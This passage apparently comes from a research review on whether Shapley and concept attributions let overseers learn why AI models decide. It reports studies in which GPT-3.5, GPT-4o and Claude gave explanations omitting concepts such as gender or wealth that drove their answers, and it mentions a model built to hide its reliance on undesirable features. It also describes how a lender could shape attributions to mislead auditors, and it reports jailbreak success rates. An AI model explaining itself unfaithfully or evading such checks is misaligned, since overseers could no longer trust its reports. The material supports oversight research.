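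Labels may score well even when the language model is untrained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can get label scores close to those for trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder, and its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three types found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

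The labels may still be true despite such results. A feature of a random network may respond to legal terms because legal texts use distinctive words. But the score then reflects a pattern in the text, and it gives an overseer no reason to think that the model learned to compute anything with that pattern.

A label can also fit the examples it was based on but not others. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that features, mostly rare ones, may stop responding when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A feature labelled "late payments" might respond to "missed three instalments" but not to "fell behind on the loan", and it would then get a share of 0 for the second applicant. Labels usually describe when a feature is active, and *From Input to Output* (2026) finds that a label can do this accurately without clearly explaining how the feature affects the output.

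Features can also depend on the training run. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that do not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained also tend to have less accurate labels. An auditor could reasonably give less weight to such a feature's share.

Errors are hardest to spot when each label looks fine by itself. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. If a "debt" feature had a similar gap for mortgages, its share would be 0 for an applicant whose only debt was a mortgage, and an auditor who looked only at that feature would conclude that debt played no part in the decision.

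It therefore makes sense to look for groups of features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match each human-labelled concept in a set of images to a small group of features, which fits the labels better than the best single feature does. A match can come from the background or from things that often appear together, so they also test whether the matched features respond when two images differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Larger autoencoders produced better statistical matches, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the change. An auditor who follows this approach would enter the whole group into the Shapley calculation as one player. The auditor would also have to report the grouping along with the share, since a different grouping could change the shares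 of all the other concepts too.

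## Do attributions match what happens when a concept is changed?

SURF checks whether a list of concepts and weights can rebuild a model's output. A more direct check is to change one concept and see whether the output changes as the concept's share of the attribution suggests. Studies that do this differ in what they change, how they change it and which output they measure, and those choices strongly affect the results.

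### Steering the features of a small language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model read single sentences from film reviews, and a sparse autoencoder split its activity at layer 7 into 32,768 features. They trained two probes to tell positive from negative sentences using the features active at the last word fragment. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the small neural network 74%. SHAP then divided each probe's score among the features.

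To measure effects, the researchers used 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They "steered" one feature at a time by raising its activity at the end of the sentence, in proportion to how strongly it is usually active. They then ran the rest of GPT-2 and recorded how much the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word changed.

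Two rank correlations summarise the results. "Importance" compares the size of each feature's average share with the size of its effect, and "direction" takes the signs into account. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The table includes two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and a simpler one that multiplies the probe's slope by the feature's distance from its average.

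| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Slope times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP's correlations for importance are weak but statistically significant, while its correlations for direction are not significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, though 20 features are too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

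The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. Each feature's score was the average of its signed shares over 2,000 sentences, and the 100 reference sentences came from the same collection of reviews. For the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in the two samples. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.52 in the 2,000 sentences. Its average share is 0.04 if the references average 0.50, and −0.06 if they average 0.55. The sign depends on which references were drawn, even though the feature always raises the probe's score. Non-linear models have the same problem. Swapping a case with its reference reverses the sign of every Shapley share, so the shares cancel out on average when both come from the same population. We should therefore expect a correlation near zero even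 if every share were correct. The probe weight doesn't have this problem, and it predicted direction best.

The correlations for importance may be slightly inflated for a related reason. The sampling differences are larger for features whose activity varies more. These features often have strong typical activity, and the experiment made larger changes to features with strong typical activity. Large average shares could therefore correlate with large effects even if the shares contained no information about what GPT-2 uses.

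On the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. An auditor can't take this agreement as confirmation that the attributions are accurate, because all three methods explained the same probe against the same reference cases and could easily share the same errors.

### Single sentences and known edits

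A feature's share in a single sentence matters more to most overseers than its average share. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest shares in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average shares. They set these features to zero one at a time and compared each effect with the feature's share in that sentence and with its average share.

| Probe and features | Importance, single sentence | Importance, average | Direction, single sentence | Direction, average |
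|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network, all | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Across all features, single-sentence shares pick out the important ones far better than average shares do, largely because they reflect which features are active. Most features with large average shares are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among active features alone, single-sentence shares do no better than average shares for the linear probe and do worse for the neural network.

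The single-sentence shares still predict direction better than the averages do, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, as the cancellation described above would. But most of the gap comes from the averages' strongly negative correlations. Among active features, the single-sentence shares have correlations of only 0.144 and 0.094, so their signs are poor predictors of what GPT-2 will do.

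Correlations this low could also mean that the measurements were too crude to detect real effects. To check, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with known effects on sentiment, either deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

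They then asked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activity the edit had changed than to randomly chosen others. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features by amounts too small to detect. Word position may also have contributed, because the inserted word always stood at the end of the sentence, next to the point where the experimenters read off the features, while the deleted word could have stood anywhere. Whatever the cause, overseers can't rely on scores like these to show whether a loan applicant was turned down because the application did not mention a steady job.

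### The probe is not the model

In this study, Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain probes but measured the effects of the interventions on GPT-2. They chose this design because people who explain a probe usually want to learn about the model. A perfect explanation of the probe could therefore still fail the test, since GPT-2 may not use the information the probe uses. GPT-2's preference between two words is also an imperfect measure of sentiment, as it moved the wrong way for about a quarter of the known edits.

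The low correlations could come from SHAP, from the probes or from the choice of test words, and two further comparisons would help to identify the source. One is to apply the same edits to the probe and record its score. For the linear probe this needs only arithmetic, since the score changes by the feature's weight times the change in its activity. The other is to use GPT-2's preference between the two words as the value function, so that SHAP explains the same quantity that the interventions measure. Even without these comparisons, the low correlations are a good reason not to present the explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model unless an intervention supports it.

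### Editing the question

An auditor can also change a concept in the input and see what the model answers, without using a probe or an attribution. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* to test the reasons language models give for their own answers. They didn't test Shapley shares, but the effects they measured could be used to check those too.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 chose which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of personal strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. So gender affected its choice, but its explanations cited traits, skills and age in both versions and never mentioned gender. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving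 skills, and another cited the older woman's life experience.

Matton and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x as

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here c is the concept's current value, 𝒞′ is the set of other values it could take, and P(Y | x) is the probability of each answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. For the nurse question, the second candidate's chance of being selected fell from 74% to 30% after the swap, which gives a divergence of 0.42.

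Measuring this effect leaves all the other concepts at their actual values, whereas computing a Shapley share requires inputs with some concepts missing. The effect is a divergence, which can't be negative, so the auditor has to look at the answers to see whom the model favours.

Matton and colleagues compare each concept's effect with how often the model's explanations treat that concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question. A correlation can be high when the numbers rise and fall together, even if their sizes differ. In the loan example, removing debt, late payments or the neighbourhood lowers the model's score by 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and the Shapley shares are 0.433, 0.233 and 0.133. The correlation between these effects and shares is above 0.99, although every share understates the effect of removal by more than a third.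 A high correlation therefore supports the ranking of the concepts but not the amounts.

### How to get by with fifty answers

The models' answers vary from call to call, so Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question. If a model's true chance of giving an answer is 50%, the rate observed in 50 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Such errors make concepts with no effect look slightly influential, because a divergence can't fall below 0.

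To reduce this noise, they fitted one statistical model to all the questions together. It groups concepts into categories, such as people's identity, their behaviour and the surrounding circumstances, and treats concepts in the same category as having effects of similar size. This pulls unusual estimates towards what is typical for their category, especially when the evidence for them is weak. The direction of an effect can still vary, so gender can favour the first person in one question and the second in another. This Bayesian pooling makes results for a whole dataset more reliable. But if gender decided the answer to one question out of thirty and none of the others, pooling would tend to understate its effect on that one. Someone reviewing a single decision would do better to collect more answers about that case.

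### Reasons that the models left out

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, the faithfulness score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the true order could easily be different, and the individual questions are more informative than these averages.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the models are asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but its explanations never gave wealth as a reason. The men's tasks had an effect of only 0.03, yet every explanation mentioned them. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT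 models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The models' explanations had cited the ambiguity of the question as the reason for not choosing either man, but the mention of rich and poor people evidently contributed. Matton and colleagues attribute that effect to safety training.

Swapping the men's wealth instead of removing it also showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when he was the rich one. Removing wealth tests whether mentioning it matters, while swapping it tests whether it matters who is rich, so an audit that used only one edit would have missed part of the effect. The choice of edit affects what is measured, as the choice of reference cases does in a Shapley calculation. GPT-3.5's answers also hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher faithfulness score, so the score is a poor basis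 for choosing the safer model.

On medical exam questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

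### Can one concept change while the rest stay the same?

Matton and colleagues assume that one concept can be changed while the others stay the same. This assumption holds well enough for the genders of two invented candidates. When concepts are closely related, however, changing only one can produce an unrealistic case, and changing one at a time misses the influence of concepts that can substitute for each other. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails on some correlated concepts and suggest changing several together.

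GPT-4o, which wrote the altered questions, also made occasional mistakes. *LIBERTy* (2026) reports a broader problem with explanations based on a language model's edits. They do well when people write the reference edits, because people and models both tend to change the text as little as possible, but badly when the reference texts are generated from a known causal process. For example, if an applicant's sex influences their career in that process, changing the sex would also change the job history, which a minimal edit leaves alone.

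The minimal edit is enough to show whether a model reacts to the word "woman" in an application. An auditor who wants to know how the applicant would have fared as a man also needs to know what else would have been different, and no language model can infer that from the application.

The three models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be assumed to hold for current systems. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) still uses the method as one of two measures to judge a technique that restricts which concepts can influence a decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a different test, and its results suggest that larger models explain themselves better. Models had to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and success rose steeply with model size, with a correlation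 of 0.87. However, a model can pass this test by finding one change that would flip its answer, without reporting everything that influenced it, which GPT-4o failed to do on the bake-sale question.

### Words that ConceptX picks out

ConceptX scores the words of a prompt, though not with true Shapley values. Amara and colleagues tested these scores by editing prompts. In their first test, on 1,000 short instructions and three language models, they kept the highest-scoring words, replaced the others with dots, and measured how similar the new response was to the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, and clearly beat it when they kept more than half of the words.

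This advantage may have little to do with the scores. ConceptX scores only content words, so it ranks words such as "the" and "of" last. Amara and colleagues say it does better because, past the halfway point, it has kept all the content words while TokenSHAP is still missing some. If so, a random ranking of the content words would also do well, but their random baseline shuffled all the words, so it didn't test this. Versions of ConceptX that scored words for a different target, such as similarity to the word "woman", did about as well as the version aimed at the original response, as one would expect if the choice of words to score mattered more than the scores.

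The second test used 240 prompts that included "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and invited a stereotyped answer. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases for each model, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. But ConceptX ranks fewer words, so the gender word is more likely to rank high by chance. In a prompt with four content words, a random ranking puts it in the top two half of the time. The version of ConceptX that targets "woman" or "man" ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often as the basic version, though a response that merely repeats the word "woman" would also raise that score.

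Amara and colleagues treat the gender word as the correct answer because they wrote the prompts to provoke bias, although they note that not every response was strongly biased. Swapping "woman" for "man" and comparing the responses, as in the nurse example, would have shown which responses depended on gender. They also read GPT-4o mini's lower scores for gender words as a sign of less bias, but ConceptX normalises the scores within each prompt, so a low score may only mean that other words mattered more.

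### Removing the word that matters most

Two further tests removed the top-ranked word or replaced it with an antonym. The first used film reviews as prompts, and a separate classifier measured how much the edit changed the sentiment of the sentence. For Gemma-3-4B, removing TokenSHAP's word shifted the predicted probability by 0.333 on average, compared with 0.297 for the best version of ConceptX. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma relies on words like "not", which ConceptX ignores. For Mistral-7B, ConceptX produced the larger shift, 0.253 compared with 0.236. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the decisive word produced a larger shift than either method, 0.417 for each model.

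That last figure is the same for Gemma and Mistral because the test runs only the classifier on the edited sentence and doesn't measure how either model responds to the edit. A method can therefore score well by finding words that carry sentiment in English, even if the model it explains didn't rely on them.

The other test avoids this problem. Amara and colleagues took 1,113 prompts designed to trick Mistral-7B into harmful answers, edited one word in each, and ran Mistral again. The table gives the proportion of attacks that succeeded after the edit. Without any edit, 46.3% succeeded.

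| How the word was chosen | Word removed | Word replaced with antonym |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| ConceptX, computed by deleting words | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| ConceptX, computed with neutral words | 28.1% | 30.9% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 23.3% | 27.8% |

This is the best evidence for ConceptX, because it shows that the chosen words affected Mistral's behaviour. Removing a random word already lowers the attack success rate from 46.3% to 38.3%, so the fair comparison is with 38.3%. Some of the improvement presumably comes from removing what the prompt asked about, which leaves Mistral answering a different and safer question. As a defence, ConceptX was no better than asking GPT-4o mini, or than adding a standard reminder to behave responsibly, which cut the success rate to 22.3%.

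The version of ConceptX that computes its scores by deleting words beat the version that uses antonyms by about four percentage points when the test deleted words, and by almost nothing when the test used antonyms. Tests like these can favor a method that computes its scores with the same kind of edit, although the antonym version did worst in the sentiment test on Mistral when the edits were antonyms.

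### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

Suppose a bank's model gives the sentence "The applicant fell behind on two loans" a refusal score of 0.90. Deleting "fell" breaks the sentence and leaves the model uncertain, so the score drops to 0.50. An attribution based on deletions will therefore give "fell" a large share of the score. A tester who deletes the top-ranked word will see the same drop and conclude that the attribution is faithful. But replacing "fell" with "got" leaves the score at 0.90. The test can't show that deleting the word was misleading, because it repeats the deletion used to compute the attribution.

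In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) describe a system that recommends food to households. They used Shapley values to divide credit among five of its components, such as a model of people's tastes and a record of what they recently ate. The shares had a correlation of 0.76 with the loss from removing each component. They point out that the test removed components in the same way as the value function, so it shows only that the shares agree with the system's behaviour under removal.

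The correlation was lower for Banzhaf values (0.60), but this doesn't show that the Shapley values are more faithful. The test compares each value with the loss from removing a component from the complete system, and both values already include that loss in their averages. With five components, it has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley value and 1/16 in the Banzhaf value, which gives the Shapley value an advantage in this test.

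An audit of small "decision models" shows how much depends on the method of removal. These models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, which makes it cheap to run them on hundreds of coalitions. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared several attribution methods on two tasks. One was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was to decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care. The patient notes were artificial, so Delaunay knew which sentences contained the medically decisive facts. These are the results for the smallest model:

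| Test | Single deletions | SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: fall in probability, top words deleted | 0.591 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs: same, with a placeholder for each word | 0.526 | 0.584 | 0.297 |
| Patients: fall in probability, top words deleted | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Patients: same, with a placeholder for each word | 0.385 | 0.426 | 0.111 |
| Patients: top words that lie in the decisive sentences | 55.1% | 48.3% | 32.5% |

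Replacing each removed word with a placeholder shrinks SHAP's lead over a random ranking from 0.463 to 0.287 on the sentence pairs. Delaunay explains the lower scores by the placeholder's absence from the models' training data. The random ranking's higher score is consistent with this, since replacing even unimportant words now affects the model's output. A tester who reported only one of the two numbers would partly be reporting the effect of the placeholder or of broken sentences.

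SHAP beats single deletions in the deletion tests, but in the last row single deletions find more of the decisive medical facts. This doesn't prove that single deletions describe the model better, because the medical test measures agreement with medicine. The model may have relied on something other than what a doctor would find decisive, even in the correctly classified cases to which Delaunay limited the comparison. The deletion tests do measure the model's behaviour, but on damaged text.

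### Planting a rule

Delaunay gave the models an arbitrary rule to get a correct answer that doesn't depend on medicine or on deletion. Under the rule, a model had to class a routine patient note as urgent if it contained a certain code word, such as "velvet". Delaunay kept only the cases in which the model obeyed, pooled the results of four models, and checked whether the code words ranked highest.

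| Rule | Single deletions | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words is enough | 71.4% | 100% |
| Any of three code words is enough | 64.3% | 100% |
| Two code words are both needed | 100% | 100% |

The figures give the proportion of the top k words that are code words, where k is the number of words in the rule. Single deletions miss some of the redundant code words, for the same reason that they missed the bankruptcy and the court judgment in the loan example, while SHAP finds them all. This supports Shapley attributions much more strongly than a deletion score would, because the instructions determine the right answer.

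The table has only 22 to 28 cases for each rule. The rules also have much larger effects than anything an auditor is likely to look for. A single code word typically raised the probability of "urgent" from below 0.02 to about 0.98. A bias that a model picked up in training might raise a refusal score by only 0.05, and sampling error or a poor choice of reference cases could easily hide an effect of that size.

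## Can an interested party shape the attribution?

Researchers computed the attributions in most of the studies so far, but in practice they often come from the company whose model is being examined. For example, *Explainable AI for Credit Risk Management*, a case study on a UK government website about a project involving the chip maker NVIDIA, lists supervisors and regulators among the people its Shapley explanations can inform. A lender has a reason to prefer some attributions to others if it expects a regulator or a refused applicant to use an explanation against it, and the method leaves it a lot of choice.

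### Choices that can each be defended

Suppose the bank would rather not draw attention to the applicant's neighbourhood, which has a share of 0.133 in the original calculation. Each row of this table changes one choice and leaves the model as it is:

| What the bank changes | How it could defend the change | Neighbourhood's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten reference applicants live in the neighbourhood | They are typical of its customers | 0.013 |
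| A car loan and a card balance replace "heavy debt" | They are different kinds of debt | 0.092 |
| Late payments and neighbourhood become "local payment risk" | A shorter list is easier to read | not reported separately |
| The shares explain the decision to refuse scores above 0.50, not the score | Applicants care about the decision | 0 |

In the last row, v is 1 if a coalition scores above 0.50 and 0 otherwise. Only coalitions with both debt and late payments score above 0.50, and all of them do, so adding the neighbourhood never changes v. At a bank that refuses only scores above 0.70, the refusal needs all three concepts, and the neighbourhood would get a third of the credit. That bank would do better to explain the score than the refusal. Il Idrissi and colleagues treat choosing what to explain as the first step of any attribution, and they base the choice on the purpose of the study.

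The bank can also combine choices. With the first two changes together, the neighbourhood's share is about 0.009, and the bank could truthfully report that the address accounts for about 1% of the difference in scores. Yet the same applicant would score 0.60 instead of 0.90 at another address. An auditor who repeated the calculation with the same settings would get the same result as the bank.

Switching to the conditional value function can move credit to a correlated concept, as it did with ethnicity in the address-only model. The bank could list the branch where people applied, which the model ignores, so that some of the neighbourhood's credit moves to the branch. The bank could justify the switch by saying that it wanted to avoid testing the model on applicants who don't exist.

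Sampling gives the bank less room to shape the attribution if the sample is large. If the bank estimates the original share from a hundred random orders, repeats this twenty times and reports the lowest result, it will typically get about 0.11. With only three orders per estimate, one estimate in eight would be exactly 0, because the neighbourhood adds nothing in half of the orders.

The choice of model is harder for an outsider to question. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict whether a patient's diabetes would progress more than the median. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. Both explanations could be right, since two models can reach the same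 answer in different ways. A company can therefore choose between similar models partly by how their explanations look.

Retraining offers the same opportunity, because it can reverse the ranking of correlated features. If both orders are equally likely, a lender that trains five models has a 97% chance of getting its preferred order at least once. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, researchers have also built a model whose attributions hide its dependence on undesirable features.

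### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. When a team debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. When a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank gains nothing from an explanation that helps the applicant prove it. People who deal with each other repeatedly lose trust if their explanations turn out to be wrong, but this does little to restrain the bank, because a refused applicant may never deal with it again.

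The applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision only if the explanation is true. However, Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for its output. Even an expert who could inspect everything would find only different ways of summarising how the model behaves. The bank can therefore pick whichever plausible summary suits it, and an auditor who objects has no correct one to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues liken the problem to clustering data, where nobody can say which of two reasonable groupings is "more correct".

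Bordt and colleagues illustrate the point by using four methods to explain one person's predicted income. SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while DiCE gave the largest to capital gains. They accept that the methods measure different things, and argue that this is why a company can choose between them.

In another test, Bordt and colleagues compared a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with one of the same kind that was trained on random labels and was 36% accurate. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. They scaled every explanation to the same total size, which may have hidden a difference in the size of the attributions. Even so, an auditor given only a chart of relative importance could not have told whether the model had learned anything.

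An attribution can still be wrong, and the argument goes too far if it denies this. Once the bank has stated its model, concepts, reference cases and value function, these determine the exact shares, and an auditor with access to the model can check them. Whether the model ignores the neighbourhood also doesn't depend on the choice of method. But there is no uniquely correct way to divide a joint effect or to choose which people to compare the applicant with.

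A bank's own attribution is therefore a poor test of whether its model is acceptable, but it can still be informative when it goes against the bank's interests. A bank has little reason to invent a share for the neighbourhood, so an auditor can take a reported share of 0.133 quite seriously but should give little weight to one near 0.

### Taking the choices away from the provider

As one remedy, the overseer can choose the concepts, the reference cases, the value function, the output to explain, the number of samples and the random seed before the bank calculates anything. The bank then cannot try twenty versions and report only one. In the loan example, an auditor who keeps debt as a single concept and requires a reference applicant from another part of town recovers the share of 0.133.

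The bank can still choose a model that looks good under the announced procedure. To prevent that, the overseer could keep the reference cases secret until the bank has committed to a model, or ask to see the other models the bank trained and its reasons for rejecting them. An overseer can also set the procedure badly, for example by making every bank use all its customers as the reference, even if most of them live in one neighbourhood.

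If the overseer can run the model, the bank's explanation hardly matters. Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner who can submit invented cases and receive the decisions, but can't see the code or the training data. They call the company's explanations useless in this situation and advise the examiner to ignore them and test the decisions directly. They recommend measures such as demographic parity, which compares how often the model approves different groups. The examiner chooses the data for these measures, and the bank can't shrink a gap in approvals by choosing different reference cases.

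By contrast, an attribution that the examiner computes can help find the inputs behind such a gap, including redundant ones that single deletions miss. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms. They mainly care that the examiner designs and runs the tests.

Access of this kind still requires some trust, because the company calculates the answers privately and could use a different model from the one it deploys. An auditor can guard against this by including past applicants whose decisions are on record. Bordt and colleagues also mention that people could pool the decisions and explanations they have received. That would give the auditor evidence that doesn't come through the company, but only about real cases, which might include no two applicants who differ only in their address.

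An examiner who also has the source code and training data can check that the company calculated its explanations properly, and can retrain the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this settles much about the explanations. If the network performs well on the company's data, an examiner would struggle to argue that its design was inappropriate just because its explanations are convenient for the company. Few examiners would have the staff to redo the work of a large development team.

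A refused applicant has none of this access and needs grounds for reversing one decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanations don't provide them. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances. Such an odd result means the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but it may still be right about this one. They analyze three other explanation methods, not Shapley values, but a strange-looking Shapley share seems to have the same weakness.

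They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The first is that the lender used incorrect information and would have decided differently without the error. The second is a fact the model didn't consider that would overturn the decision. The third is that equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant, which makes the lender's freedom to choose a model an argument in the applicant's favor. If two equally good credit models agreed on 94% of applicants, as the diabetes models did on patients, the choice between them would decide the outcome for the other 6%.

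### What regulators say about Shapley explanations

Financial regulators know about these weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, though the views are their own. They report that SHAP was one of the two most widely used explanation methods in a survey of UK financial institutions. They warn that methods such as SHAP can misrepresent a model, change drastically after small changes in the data, and produce plausible but misleading accounts. They also cite Bordt and colleagues on the lack of a true explanation to compare these accounts with.

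Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require several explanation methods for complex models. This would help if the supervisor chose the methods and saw every result. Otherwise, it would give the firm more results to choose from. They also suggest allowing some models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if they perform much better than simpler ones. Firms using these models would need safeguards such as human oversight, an automatic way to halt the model, and frequent stability tests, some of them run by third parties. These safeguards are more robust than an explanation supplied by the firm, because they don't depend on how the firm divides the credit.

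The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes a similar position in a 2025 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It says supervisors could make the use of complex AI systems conditional on tools such as Shapley values, while recognising their limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider simpler models. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. The insurer doesn't say whom it compared the customer with, so the customer can't tell what the 20% for location means.

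US rules on credit refusals set a standard of accuracy but don't prescribe a method. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes Regulation B, under which it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may just say "length of residence".

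The comment suggests picking the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for either of the two comparison groups that Sudjianto and Burakov describe. In a scorecard that only adds up points, each factor's shortfall is the same size as its interventional Shapley share against the same group. A model with joint effects has no separate points for each factor, so a lender needs a rule to produce them. The comment also allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it doesn't mention Shapley values or explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

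In 2022, the CFPB reminded lenders in a circular that they must give specific reasons even if they use a complex algorithm they don't understand. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the withdrawal didn't amend Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes further in one respect. It requires banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This gives applicants one of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, without relying on an attribution.

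The EU's AI Act doesn't prescribe a method either. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The full wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". It doesn't specify how to identify those elements or what to compare the applicant with. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, states that the rules for these high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, so the postponement may not cover it.

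EU law on personal data and consumer credit already gives applicants other rights. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a February 2025 Court of Justice ruling on a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough. Since 20 November 2026, consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can also request a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision.

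The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The loan applicant would then learn that the score would have been 0.60 at an address outside the neighbourhood, which a share of 0.133 doesn't convey. A lender would still have to choose which changes to mention. Bordt and colleagues found more than a hundred changes that would have reversed the prediction for each person in a German credit dataset. The ruling also doesn't let a company withhold information from an overseer as a trade secret. The company must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

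## Do attributions help people find out why a model acted?

Even an attribution that nobody has tried to influence is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusions from it. Most experiments on this have asked people to judge single cases, such as possibly fraudulent card payments, with and without a Shapley explanation of the model's score. The explanations haven't reliably improved people's decisions, but in several experiments they made people more confident in those decisions.

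### Reviewing cases with an explanation

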